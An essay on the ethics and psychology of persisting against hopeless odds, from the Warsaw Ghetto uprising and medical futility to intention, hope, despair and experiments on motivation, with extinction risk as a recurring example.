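On 19 April 1943, German forces entered the Warsaw Ghetto to round up the remaining Jews and send them to their deaths. According to Tikvah's *Gvald, Jews, Don't Despair* (2026), Jewish fighters resisted until 16 May with whatever weapons they could smuggle in or make. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* cites the historian Yisrael Gutman's estimate of about 750 fighters. Mordechai Anielewicz, aged 24, commanded the larger of their two organizations. In his last letter, quoted in Jewish Journal's *They Have Not Died in Vain*, he called armed resistance and revenge "facts".

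The fighters knew that they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". Few people think they did wrong. But according to the encyclopedia article *Just War*, the traditional theory of just war permits a war only if it has a reasonable chance of success, in order to prevent futile damage. Many theories of individual self-defence have a similar success condition, under which a person may harm an attacker only if doing so averts the threat or has a reasonable chance of averting it. *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (Husak 2018) quotes Suzanne Uniacke's view that a person can't justify force as self-defence unless he believes it can fend off the threat to some extent. If this is right, the fighters had no right of self-defence against the soldiers who had come to kill them, because the soldiers were so much stronger.

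The philosopher Daniel Statman proposed a solution in the journal *Ethics* in 2008. He argued that an attacker who treats people as mere objects threatens their honour as well as their lives. By resisting, they show the attacker, themselves and anyone watching that they are not passive objects. On his account, the fighters met the success condition because they succeeded in defending their honour. *Against Moral Taint* (2021) defends this view, arguing that if self-defence has to protect some interest of the victim's, honour is the best candidate in hopeless cases.

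Counting the defence of honour as success may make success too easy. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes Statman as saying that determined resistance necessarily achieves its goal, however hopeless it is. But if every determined victim meets the condition for success, that condition rules out little. A government that sent a hundred thousand conscripts to die in an unwinnable war of defence could also say that it had saved the nation's honour.

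It is also unclear how much harm defending honour can justify. *Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan, 2023) points out that people may not respond to insults with serious violence, however grave the insults are. Fairly minor threats to honour can't justify killing soldiers. But if threats to honour are serious enough to justify killing, they should also count in ordinary cases, since most attackers show contempt for their victims. A victim could then do more harm than the physical attack alone would justify. Statman avoids this by letting the physical threat determine how much force is proportionate, but only when the victim can't avert that threat, which he admits is odd.

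In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen considers a woman who can escape a murderous attacker safely and call the police, or stand her ground and kill him. Bowen finds it plausible that she could permissibly break his leg for the sake of her honour, but not that she could permissibly kill him. He also asks why affirming one's honour should require hurting anyone.

Hereth develops a related objection. Most people in the ghetto didn't fight. If they lost their honour as a result, Statman's view is insulting to them, as it would be to a rape victim who didn't resist. If they kept it, the fighters could also have kept theirs without violence. Their violence would then have been unnecessary, and self-defence normally permits only the least harmful means that would work.

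### Other defences of the fighters

Flanigan thinks people who resist hopelessly are protesting rather than defending anything. Protest expresses their rejection of a wrong, and it is a fitting response to a wrong they can't prevent, much as gratitude is a fitting response to kindness. His example is Frederick Douglass, who fought back while enslaved against Covey, a notorious "slave breaker". Douglass told Covey that he meant to resist "come what might", because Covey had treated him like a brute for six months. Covey never beat him again, but Douglass had decided to fight whether or not it would work.

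A fitting protest has to be adequate to the wrong, and Flanigan thinks that saying "no" may not be enough when the wrong is sufficiently severe. Victims still have no duty to fight, because a response can be fitting without being required, just as nobody is obliged to praise everyone who deserves it. This is an advantage over the honour view, because on Flanigan's view people who didn't fight have lost nothing. The claim that violence can be more fitting than peaceful protest is the weak point. Flanigan replies that non-violence often burdens victims more, and that it usually expresses a love that the attacker doesn't deserve. This is unlikely to convince someone who doesn't already find the violence fitting, because Flanigan treats fittingness as an idea that can't be explained by anything more basic.

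A simpler defence of the ghetto fighters doesn't depend on their chances of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people who join a murderous attack lose their right not to be killed, even if killing them won't save their victims. If so, the fighters wronged none of the soldiers they killed. But the view also implies that pointless harm doesn't wrong an attacker. This is hard to accept when the attacker is blameless. For example, a homeowner might attack a visitor he honestly mistakes for an escaped murderer, when the visitor could avoid him by stepping aside. The implication is much easier to accept for soldiers emptying a ghetto.

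A third possibility is to replace the fixed requirement of a reasonable chance with a trade-off. *The Limits of Self-Defense* argues that the best defensive option best balances its probability of success against the harm it will do. A very small chance can then be enough if the alternative is certain death and the harm falls on the killers. The fighters also had some chance of survival. One of them, Marek Edelman, was still giving interviews three decades after the war, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Banality of Heroism*.

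### Costs to other people

All of these arguments are about harming attackers. Harming an innocent person is much harder to justify. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the good achieved has to be substantially greater than the harm. Preserving someone's honour does not seem important enough to justify killing a bystander.

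This was a real question in the ghetto. When the mass deportations began in July 1942, some Jewish leaders opposed armed resistance because they feared that the Germans would respond by killing everyone, and hoped that most people would survive if nobody fought. At that point honour would have been a poor reason to fight, since it meant gambling with the lives of people who might otherwise have lived. By April 1943 the Germans had murdered most of the ghetto's population, and the fighters expected them to murder the rest in any case, so the objection had lost most of its force. (The uprising still has critics. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews moral objections that a number of rabbis have raised.)

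People may also not want anyone to make a last stand on their behalf. Several philosophers think it is wrong to defend someone by force if she validly refuses. If family members would rather spend their last weeks hiding together, a fighter who gives away their hiding place can't excuse himself by saying he was defending their honour too.

### Disasters without an attacker

People who try to stop an asteroid aren't defending their honour in Statman's sense, because nobody has insulted them. They aren't protesting either on Flanigan's account, which requires protest to be directed at whoever is responsible for the wrong.

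But they don't need either justification. The success condition limits the harm that people may do to others, and someone who spends her evenings on a hopeless plan to deflect an asteroid isn't harming anyone. At worst, she is wasting her time. A low chance of success is therefore a much stronger objection to a plan that hurts people than to one that only takes up the time of those working on it.

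Many of the disasters people now fear would have human causes, which gives protest a target. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that it can be important to say "no" even when one is pessimistic about changing anything, and that some protests that failed to end oppression were worthwhile anyway. Its author has extended this idea to climate resistance. The argument seems right about a march outside the offices of a company that is endangering everyone. It is weaker when the protest burdens people with little responsibility for the danger. If protesters block a road and delay an ambulance, they can't defend the delay by saying that they were expressing themselves. They would have to show that the protest was likely to do enough good, which a pessimist about protest can't easily do.

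### Futile treatment

*A Slow Guide* compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill relative for whom there is no known treatment, though there may be an experimental one. Doctors have argued for decades about when to stop treating such patients. In *Medical Futility* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it was useless in the last 100 similar cases. The table shows how likely 100 failures in a row would be if the treatment sometimes worked.

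| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

A hundred failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below about 3%, but they hardly count against a rate of 1%. So even in medicine, where doctors can count cases, "futile" usually means "very unlikely to work" rather than "impossible".

Schneiderman and his colleagues also counted a treatment as futile if it only kept a permanently unconscious patient alive. Critics objected that this is a judgement about what makes life worth living, which doctors have no special authority to make. In 1991, for example, a Minneapolis hospital wanted to take Helga Wanglie, a woman in her eighties, off her ventilator because she would never regain consciousness. Her husband wanted her kept on it. Both sides agreed that the ventilator would keep her alive but unconscious,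 and disagreed about whether that was worth doing. A court left the decision to her husband, and she died a few days later.

In 2015 the American Thoracic Society and four other medical organizations recommended calling a treatment futile only if it can't achieve its intended physical effect. If a treatment might work but doctors think it would be wrong to provide, they recommended calling it "potentially inappropriate" and settling the dispute by a fair procedure. The same distinction is useful when people call work against a catastrophe futile. Some mean that the work can't change the outcome, which is a factual claim, while others mean that the chance of success is too small to be worth the sacrifice, which depends on what else they value.

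A competent patient may refuse a treatment that has a real chance of saving her, because she is the one who would bear the pain and lost time. Her doctors must then stop, but they still have to relieve her pain and keep her company. Similarly, someone who gives up on preventing a disaster still has duties to the people who will live through it or die in it. But a patient's right to refuse covers only her own life, so it doesn't allow anyone to turn down humanity's last chance. A researcher who resigns withdraws only her own work, and others can carry on.

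### When a person may stop

Parents have duties to their children that strangers don't share. *A Slow Guide* quotes a letter to an infant daughter in which her mother says she can't promise a good world but hopes to give her a good childhood. Caring about a child's survival doesn't require a parent to spend every hour trying to prevent extinction. Suppose again that an hour of work raises the log odds of avoiding extinction by one part in a billion, and that the chance of success is 1%. The hour then raises the child's own chance of survival by about one in a hundred billion. An hour of reading to her is surely better for her, so the reason to work the extra hour is almost entirely the benefit to the other eight billion people.

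Their claim is strong, though, and most moral theories need some way to limit it. Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight. Suppose a person counts each hour of her own time as much as a thousand hours of a stranger's life, and that each life she saves would last another 400,000 hours. At a 1% chance of success, an hour of her work saves about 32,000 hours of life in expectation, so she still has to work. Her duty ends only when the chance of success falls below about 0.03%.

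Above that level, however, she has to keep working, because the same calculation applies every hour. She could stop only if exhaustion or something else made her time more valuable to her. Garrett Cullity argues in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) that people should instead consider how much they have already given in total. On this view, someone who has spent ten hard years on a problem might be free to stop even if her next hour would do a great deal of good. Some limit of this kind seems right, though it is hard to say exactly where it lies. It would also allow a tired person to stop without first convincing herself that the effort is hopeless.

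How she stops also matters. If colleagues have built a project around her, or she has promised to finish a piece of work, she owes them notice and a proper handover. If she is the only person who knows how to do something important, she may have to stay until she has taught someone else.

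## Can a person try hard without expecting to succeed?

A campaigner who thinks a treaty has a 1% chance of being signed may have good reason to keep working for it. But if she says "I intend to get this treaty signed, though it almost certainly won't happen", she sounds confused. Many philosophers think intending to do something partly consists in believing you will do it. If they are right, someone who sees how bad the odds are can't intend to prevent a catastrophe, and she might have to choose between honest beliefs and wholehearted effort.

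### Intending without believing

One reason to tie intention to belief is that people usually announce an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which looks like a statement of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Intentions also support plans, and the philosopher John Schwenkler points out that someone who intends to go to a conference in February will book a hotel and keep those days free. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) raises the problem that if people didn't generally believe they would do what they intend, it would be hard to explain how intentions help them coordinate.

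There are apparent counterexamples, though. Donald Davidson described a man writing on a pad and trying to make ten carbon copies. He may be intentionally making all ten without knowing that he is. A forgetful person can also intend to post her bills on the way to work without believing that she will remember.

Some philosophers therefore defend a weaker condition, that a person can't rationally intend to do something she believes she will fail to do. Whether a pessimist meets this condition depends on what counts as believing. On Holton's definition, which Archer sets out in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, a person fully believes something only if she treats it as a live possibility and doesn't treat its opposite as one. By that standard, a campaigner who thinks there is a 1% chance that governments will sign the treaty, and still plans for that case, doesn't fully believe she will fail.

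Holton also thinks that people have partial intentions. Suppose a tree has fallen across your driveway. You plan to lever it off with a crowbar, to cut it up with a chainsaw if that fails, then to drag it away with your car, and as a last resort to pay a removal company. Holton would say you partially intend each of these. An intention is partial if it serves some end and the person has at least one alternative intention for that end. Partial intentions don't have to be consistent with each other, so you can have several even though you won't carry them all out. Holton concludes that an intention doesn't include a belief in success, although there are rational requirements on how the two should fit together.

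Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, thinks ordinary intentions can serve the same purpose if they include conditions. You fully intend to lever the tree off, and fully intend to use the chainsaw if levering fails. Archer suggests, more simply, that you intend to clear the driveway and intend to *try* each method.

Archer's suggestion fits work against a catastrophe better than Holton's does. By Holton's definition, a person has a partial intention only if she has another plan for the same end. A campaigner whose only plan is the treaty therefore doesn't have a partial intention, however unlikely she is to succeed. But she can intend to try, as Archer suggests.

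On Archer's account, trying to do something is quite demanding. Emma goes to an auction with 500 dollars and bids on a vase, but stops when the price passes 350. She has then stopped trying to buy it, because she is no longer doing something that she can do and believes is necessary to buy it. Similarly, a campaigner who refuses to meet the one legislator whose vote the treaty needs has stopped trying to get it ratified, even if she still spends every weekend handing out leaflets.

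So a person can try hard without believing anything false about her chances. It is harder to say whether she can keep trying for years, and several philosophers have asked whether she could reasonably be more confident of success than an outsider would be.

### Confidence that improves the odds

The philosopher and psychologist William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap. He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, he may well clear the gap, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and then fall. The example appears in James's collection *The Will to Believe* (1897). In its title essay, he argues that people are sometimes entitled to believe something without sufficient evidence, when the choice is important and unavoidable and the evidence can't settle it.

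Does this allow the climber a false belief? Suppose his chance of clearing the gap rises steadily with his confidence $b$, from 20% if he is sure he will fall to 80% if he is sure he will make it:

$$\text{chance of success} = 0.2 + 0.6\,b$$

His confidence is accurate only at 50%, where it equals his actual chance. If he makes himself certain, he has the best possible chance, but he overestimates it by 20 points. That is a small price for a man on a ledge. In other cases confidence can be accurate at more than one level. If being 90% confident would give him a 90% chance, and being 10% confident would give him a 10% chance, he would be right either way and should obviously prefer to be confident. (It isn't clear that people can form beliefs like this on purpose, as critics of the idea have pointed out.)

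The tradeoff is much worse for the campaigner. Suppose half-hearted work would raise the treaty's chance from 1% to 1.01%, and confident work to 1.02%. If she became certain of success to gain that extra hundredth of a percentage point, her belief would be wrong by about 99 points. The climber's overconfidence also stops mattering once he lands, whereas hers would affect every later decision about which projects to support and what to tell other people.

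James has another example that is closer to her situation. A few bandits can rob a train full of brave passengers because the bandits can rely on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone comes to help. If every passenger believed that the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. Governments may similarly refuse a treaty because each expects the others to refuse. If so, a shared belief that everyone will sign could lead them all to sign.

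But one passenger's private faith doesn't achieve this, because if he stands up alone, he gets shot. It would help the passengers to learn that each of them will stand if the others do. A passenger can honestly say that about himself without overestimating anyone else's courage.

### Deciding to persist and predicting it

A person's confidence that she will persevere differs from her confidence in the result. Marušić (2015), in *Evidence and agency*, considers resolutions to do something difficult, such as quitting smoking. Someone who seriously resolves to quit seems to need to believe that she will, but she knows that many people who made the same resolution broke it. Marušić argues that if keeping the resolution is important to her, she can rationally believe that she will keep it, even though her evidence suggests a significant chance that she won't.

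His reason is that whether she smokes is up to her, so she shouldn't settle the question by prediction alone. In the lecture slides *Theoretical philosophy*, Gava explains how this differs from believing something because the belief is useful. The smoker's belief is about something she means to make true by her actions. Marušić also rejects the easier option of promising only to try. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, he discusses why such promises are in bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for hiding from one's own freedom. A husband who promises to *try* to be faithful is treating his future conduct as something outside his control.

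*The Promising Puzzle* replies that the conflict with the evidence is often only apparent, because our evidence often does support believing that we will do what many other people have failed to do. For example, a smoker who has thrown away her cigarettes, joined a support group and told her children has evidence about herself that the average relapse rate leaves out. If the argument is right, she may not need to go beyond her evidence to believe that she will quit.

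Marušić's view can permit a belief that turns out to be false, but only a belief about what the person herself will do. The campaigner may believe that she will spend five years on the treaty, even if most campaigners leave sooner, though colleagues who would have to rely on her for all five years may still consider that record. She can't use the same argument to believe that nearly 200 governments will sign, because that isn't up to her. So she should honestly promise only to try to get the treaty signed, but "I'll try" would be an evasive answer if she were asked whether she will come to meetings.

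### How much bad news should it take to stop?

People often give up because they lose confidence that more effort will succeed, not because they run out of willpower. Morton and Paul (2018) therefore argue in *Grit* that perseverance is partly a way of handling evidence. An earlier draft describes a scholar whose paper is rejected by yet another journal and a person who fails a physical test, both of whom may take the setback as strong evidence that they lack the ability to reach their goal. People who persevere need more evidence than an impartial observer would before they lower their expectations. Morton and Paul think this can be reasonable up to a point, because the same evidence often allows more than one rational response.

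Suppose publishers reject 90% of the good novels they receive and 99% of the bad ones. A writer who was 50% confident that her novel is good should be about 28% confident after ten rejections. One who started at 70% should be about 47% confident. Neither starting point is clearly unreasonable, and nobody knows the real rejection rates exactly, so one sensible writer might stop here and another might send her novel to an eleventh publisher. After 50 rejections, though, even the more confident writer should be only about 2% confident.

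On this view, a person may be slow to accept bad news but must not ignore it. She will sometimes go on believing in a failing project longer than an observer would. Morton and Paul add that how reasonable this is depends partly on whether she lives under severe scarcity or oppression. A writer with no savings can lose far more than one with a comfortable income by spending another year on a bad novel.

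The view is harder to apply when other people rely on the estimate. A novelist's opinion of her own talent mostly affects only her, but governments and colleagues may act on what a safety researcher says about the risk of extinction. The researcher could demand strong evidence before abandoning her project while reporting the overall risk as an impartial observer would. But her estimate of the project's chances must still be roughly consistent with the risk she reports, because a very high overall risk limits how much she can expect from work she is certain to do.

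The campaigner can also persist without adjusting her beliefs. Holton describes a resolution as an intention paired with a second intention not to abandon the first in the face of expected temptation. He thinks it is generally reasonable not to reconsider a resolution unless one learns something new. The campaigner might know that on bad evenings she will find her effort pointless. If she now thinks that judgement would be mistaken, she can resolve to work until the end of the year and refuse to reconsider when she feels low. Ginet thinks such resolutions are rational because the person expects the later judgement to be mistaken. New information, such as the collapse of the negotiations, would still be a reason to reconsider.

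This lets her hold firmly to her aim while being willing to change her method. MIRI kept its aim after it concluded that a research programme had largely failed.

### What hope adds

On the traditional definition, to hope for something is to want it and believe that it is possible but not certain. Nearly every pessimist hopes for survival in this sense, even one who wants to survive but can't get out of bed because they think the chance is only 1%.

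Adrienne Martin gives a clearer example of the problem in *How We Hope* (2014). Alan and Bess both have terminal cancer and join an early trial of a new drug. Both badly want to be cured and think the drug has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Alan says he is taking part mainly to help future patients, while Bess says the possibility of a cure keeps her going. They have the same desire and belief, but Bess has far more hope.

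Luc Bovens, in *The Value of Hope* (1999), thinks hope also requires mental imaging, which means spending time picturing what the hoped-for result would be like. Ladish, for example, writes in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he enjoys thinking about a glorious future and that this helps him get up in the morning. Picturing success may also help a person find ways to reach it. It doesn't require a higher estimate of the odds, although a person who vividly imagines something every day may start to overestimate its odds.

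In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), Philip Pettit says that substantial hope means acting as if the desired result will happen, or at least has a good chance, whatever one actually believes. He compares this to precaution, in which people act as if a bad result were more likely than they think. A patient whose mood rose and fell with each test result might be unable to get anything done, and could be steadier if she lived on the assumption that she would recover.

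A person with Pettit's kind of hope acts on an assumption she thinks is probably false, without having to believe it. This is usually harmless if it motivates a campaigner to work. If she also used the assumption to choose between projects, she would face the problem with comfortable assumptions that Yudkowsky warned about.

On Martin's own account, Bess treats her desire for a cure as a reason to plan, feel and daydream hopefully, and the chance of a cure as good enough to justify doing so. Alan doesn't. They can agree on all the facts, and neither has made a mistake. This seems the best of these accounts for a catastrophe that depends mostly on other people, because it doesn't require a person to raise her estimate or pretend that she has more influence than she does. How high the chance must be should depend on what she uses it to justify, so a 1% chance is enough for a daydream but not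 for cancelling her life insurance.

*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) connects hope to perseverance more directly. It argues that hopeful people deciding whether to carry on give extra weight to an option that might go very well, compared with one that will very likely go fairly well. They are the opposite of Buchak's cautious person, who gives unlikely good results less weight than expected utility theory does. Such hope could keep someone going against very bad odds without distorting her forecast. But it is an attitude to risk, and she should be wary of indulging it if others would suffer from her failure.

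### Two kinds of despair

In *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon treats despair as a loss of hope, and separates despair about the goal from despair about one's own efficacy. A person might despair because she thinks too few people will cut their emissions voluntarily for the cuts to work, or because she thinks her own cuts make no difference, whatever anyone else does. McKinnon argues that both judgements are unsound.

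Despair about the goal usually involves treating "people probably won't" as "people can't". Most drivers probably won't give up their cars next year, but nothing prevents them from doing so. Despair about efficacy often involves treating a small effect as no effect, which is as doubtful here as it was for one signature on a petition.

The two kinds of despair are also independent, since someone can be confident that the world will deal with climate change and still think her own efforts are irrelevant.

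McKinnon argues only that people should give up a certainty of failure that they aren't entitled to, which doesn't require them to believe anything false. But this requirement is easy to meet. A person who gives humanity one chance in a billion isn't certain of failure, yet she might reasonably decide to do something else if her work could at best raise the chance to two in a billion.

The argument is also more encouraging about climate change than about extinction. Warming can be more or less severe, so people who miss one target can still prevent some of the harm and see that they have done so. A campaign against extinction may lower the risk by a percentage point without anyone ever being able to tell.

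### Changing the goal or the mood

Suppose someone cares a great deal about humanity's survival but thinks that nothing she does has a decent chance of securing it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* suggests that she could change her psychology, her beliefs or her goal. The best option would be to become someone who isn't discouraged by bad odds, but few people manage this. More people believe that the odds are better than they are. Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal.

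In his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky tells readers not to invest all their emotion in survival, which they probably won't get, and to aim instead for dignity, which they can achieve. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* cites his claim that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. A researcher may well have a 70% chance of slightly improving humanity's odds, even if her chance of saving it is far lower. Some unwinnable video games rely on the same psychology. The enemies get stronger until they kill the player, but people still play hard to last longer than they did before.

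The goal protects accurate beliefs fairly well. The 60-second summary says that changing a goal should do less damage than holding a false belief, which spreads as people draw further conclusions from it. Yudkowsky's post also says that people must keep living mentally in the world they think is real, however sad it is.

A person who pursues the new goal may stop serving the old one. In ordinary speech, "dignified" suggests something calm and noble, so a person might choose a fine public gesture over a tedious, slightly embarrassing task that would help more. Yudkowsky guards against this by defining dignity in terms of the odds of survival, but those odds are too small for most people to estimate. One of Ladish's readers thinks people are better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in death. This is plausible when the choice is between giving an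 honest warning and keeping quiet, but much less so when it is between two technical research programmes.

Ladish objects that the phrase is depressing. It makes him think of terminally ill patients who accept death, though one reader suggested that dying in a fight, as a soldier might, was closer to what Yudkowsky meant. Ladish finds it more motivating to look for ways to win while admitting that he probably won't. He also reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Ladish's approach keeps beliefs accurate as long as he states the odds honestly, but some readers doubted that everyone who adopted it would do so. He is very confident that "dignity" is counterproductive for him but not very confident that his alternative is better for people in general, and neither side can claim much more than that from its own experience.

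Nate Soares gives advice about mood rather than goals in *Detach the grim-o-meter* (2015). People who start to care about the whole world often feel that their mood ought to reflect how the whole world is doing, and then they are grim all the time. Soares advises them to disconnect their mood from the state of the world. They can still think the risk is 95% while enjoying breakfast, and they save the energy that constant grimness would use up. Ladish says he has done this because his grimness wasn't helping. The advice could go wrong if someone became so comfortable that she stopped thinking about the danger, since her beliefs would then be accurate but wouldn't affect what she did.

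*A Slow Guide* warns particularly against never thinking about doom, arguing that a person who does this is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. It accepts changing how you feel by making your beliefs truer or by changing the world, but not by deceiving yourself or distracting yourself so thoroughly that you deal with the problem less well. Keeping a gratitude journal is therefore acceptable, because it draws attention to good things without drawing it away from bad ones, but using drugs or playing addictive video games is not.

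He advises making room for grief, an approach he adapts from acceptance and commitment therapy. A person accepts the feeling and can still try to change the situation that causes it. He finds that the grief is more likely to fade into the background when he doesn't struggle against it.

This proposal does the most to protect accurate beliefs, because it doesn't depend on the news being bearable, but it is less certain to keep people working. One reader thought that so much deliberate attention to doom resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals for keeping one's estimate high. He said it helped to list doom third among the things he cares about, after his job and his family. The essay acknowledges that fear of doom can come with anxiety or depression that needs its own treatment.

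The essay and Soares disagree less than they seem to. A person can forget about extinction during dinner and still face it when she decides what to work on. She should be more suspicious if she feels cheerful specifically about her project. *A Slow Guide* raises the concern that many people who put their chance of success at 3% feel in their gut that it is much higher. One way to check is to ask such a person what she will do if the project fails, because someone who really believes the 3% has probably thought about it.

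## What does expecting catastrophe do to effort in practice?

A person can have good reason to keep working against very bad odds and still stop trying. Psychologists and economists have studied when people give up, mostly with short tasks and small prizes. Their results only partly support the common belief that pessimism makes people passive.

### How motivation varies with the odds

People try hardest when success and failure are equally likely, according to a model that Atkinson (1957) set out in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*. In this model, a person's motivation to do a task depends on how much she cares about achievement in general, $M$, on the probability she gives to success, $P$, and on how attractive success would be. Atkinson assumed that people take more pride in succeeding at harder tasks, so he set the attraction at $1-P$:

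$$\text{motivation} = M \times P \times (1-P)$$

Motivation is then $0.25M$ at an even chance of success, $0.09M$ at a 10% chance and about $0.01M$ at 1%. Atkinson's formula has the same form as the slope of the success curve, but it describes how much a person wants to do an hour's work rather than how much that hour achieves.

Atkinson thought that some people mainly want to avoid failure. He predicted that, given a choice, they would prefer tasks that are very easy, where they would rarely fail, or nearly impossible, where failing is no embarrassment. But if they had to do one particular task, they too would work hardest at even odds. To test this, he offered students a small cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks, and varied their chances by telling them how many rivals and prizes there were. Both the students who cared a lot about achievement and those who cared less did better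 at intermediate chances than at the extremes.

Later studies gave only weak support to the prediction that people who fear failure prefer very easy or very hard tasks. In the 1960s Edwin Locke collected experiments in which people with hard goals, which they often missed, got more done than people with easy ones.

Atkinson's model is a poor fit for catastrophes because difficulty doesn't make people value humanity's survival more. If the value of success is fixed, the formula implies that motivation rises steadily with the probability of success and is highest when success is certain and nobody needs to try. Atkinson meant the model for situations in which achievement is the only reason to act.

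Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory explains Locke's results more easily. It assumes that people avoid wasting effort, so they put in about as much as a task seems to need. Effort therefore rises with difficulty until success seems impossible or not worth the effort, then drops sharply. In *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, Gendolla (2025) counts more than 150 published studies that support the theory's basic predictions. These studies measure effort through heart activity and blood pressure because people's reports of their own effort are ambiguous. Gendolla has spent 25 years on research based on the theory, so the count comes from a supporter, and the tasks in his own experiments usually last only about five minutes.

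In some of those experiments, Gendolla and his colleagues made people sad or happy with videos or music, then gave them a memory or attention task. Sad people found every task harder, so they put more effort into easy tasks than happy people did but gave up sooner on difficult ones. If a task was obviously impossible, hardly anyone tried, whatever their mood. Mood also stopped affecting effort when people had an outside explanation for it. A campaigner who knows she feels gloomy because she slept badly may therefore be less likely to conclude that her campaign is hopeless.

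At a 10% chance of success, Atkinson's model predicts weak motivation, whereas Brehm's allows for very strong effort as long as success seems possible and worth the effort. But Brehm's theory is about difficulty, which isn't the same as bad odds. Buying a raffle ticket is easy, for example, even though the ticket will probably lose. The theory predicts that a treaty's supporters will work harder on the draft if the treaty will probably fail because it is hard to draft, but will stop if the obstacle is a hostile parliament they can't reach. Brehm's theory also predicts that when people can't tell how difficult a task is, their effort depends directly on how much success matters to them. This may well describe people working on a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent.

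### Learned helplessness

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that most dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks never learned to escape later ones, even though they only had to jump over a low hurdle. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the experiment that Seligman and Maier designed to find out why. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of these dogs had a partner that received exactly the same shocks at the same times but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. When the dogs were later given shocks they could escape, only the partners failed to do so.

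Seligman and Maier concluded that the partners had learned that nothing they did mattered, and expected this to stay true. They called this learned helplessness. They defined control by comparing the probability of relief if the animal acts with the probability if it doesn't, so any influence counts as control, however small. They found that dogs that had first learned to stop shocks didn't become passive after a later series they couldn't stop.

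Half a century later, *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016) reversed the explanation. In the new account, prolonged shocks produce passivity by default because they strongly activate certain serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. When an animal can stop the shocks, its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. The animal learns that it has control, not that it is helpless, and this learning protects it later. The evidence comes mainly from rats that could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues report that drugs that activate the brainstem cells make rats behave as if they had received inescapable shocks, and that inhibiting the cells during inescapable shocks prevents the later effects.

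If something similar is true of people, someone could become passive after years of bad news without ever concluding that her efforts are useless. Telling her they are useful might then help less than letting her see some of them work. This extrapolates a long way from research on shocked rats, though. A person who reads a forecast of extinction isn't yet suffering from it, and someone trying to prevent it rarely gets feedback as clear as the rat gets from its wheel.

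### Falling behind in a contest

Economists have found that some people work less hard when they are losing, even when more effort would help them just as much. In an experiment published in 2012, David Gill and Victoria Prowse had pairs of people compete for a prize by moving sliders on a screen. One person in each pair saw the other's score before starting. Each slider this second player positioned correctly raised her chance of winning by one percentage point, however far behind she was. Yet second players tended to do less when the score they had to beat was high. Gill and Prowse attribute this to a wish to avoid disappointment.

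Evidence from professional sport is weaker. In 2011 the economist Jennifer Brown reported that golfers scored worse in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered than in those he missed, but Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later reexamined the data and disputed this. Jonah Berger and Devin Pope found that basketball teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead, which suggests that a small deficit might motivate people. A later study of several sports found no such general effect.

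Expecting to lose a contest also isn't much like expecting a catastrophe, because a golfer who eases off gives up some prize money and can try again next week.

### When pessimism makes itself true

Expecting others to give up can be a good reason to give up too. Suppose two villages share a river, and each can build half of a dam at a cost of 2. Unless both build their halves, a flood will cost each village 10.

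| Result for one village | The other builds | The other doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −2 | −12 |
| It doesn't build | −10 | −10 |

If a village thinks the other will build with probability $q$, building costs it 2 and avoids an expected loss of $10q$, so it should build only if $q$ is above 20%. If each village puts the other's chance of building at 10%, neither builds, the flood comes, and their pessimism looks justified. If each had put it at 30%, both would have built and been safe. With ten villages that each have to build a section, a village should build only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all nine others will. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 84% likely to build.

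A gloomy forecast can make the villages more or less likely to build. If it leads them to expect a loss of 40 from a flood instead of 10, each should build as long as the other is at least 5% likely to build. If it leads them to believe that neighbours never cooperate, they may stop trusting each other and let the flood happen. The effect of pessimism on effort can therefore depend on whether people are pessimistic about the danger or about each other.

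Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested how groups respond to different risks of losing money. Each group had six players, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, each player risked losing all of that money. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

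| Risk of losing one's savings if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected savings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Groups cooperated more when the risk was higher, and those that failed at 90% risk missed the target only narrowly. The results at lower risks aren't surprising, since players facing a 50% risk could expect to do just as well if nobody paid as if the group met the target, and players facing a 10% risk could expect to do considerably better.

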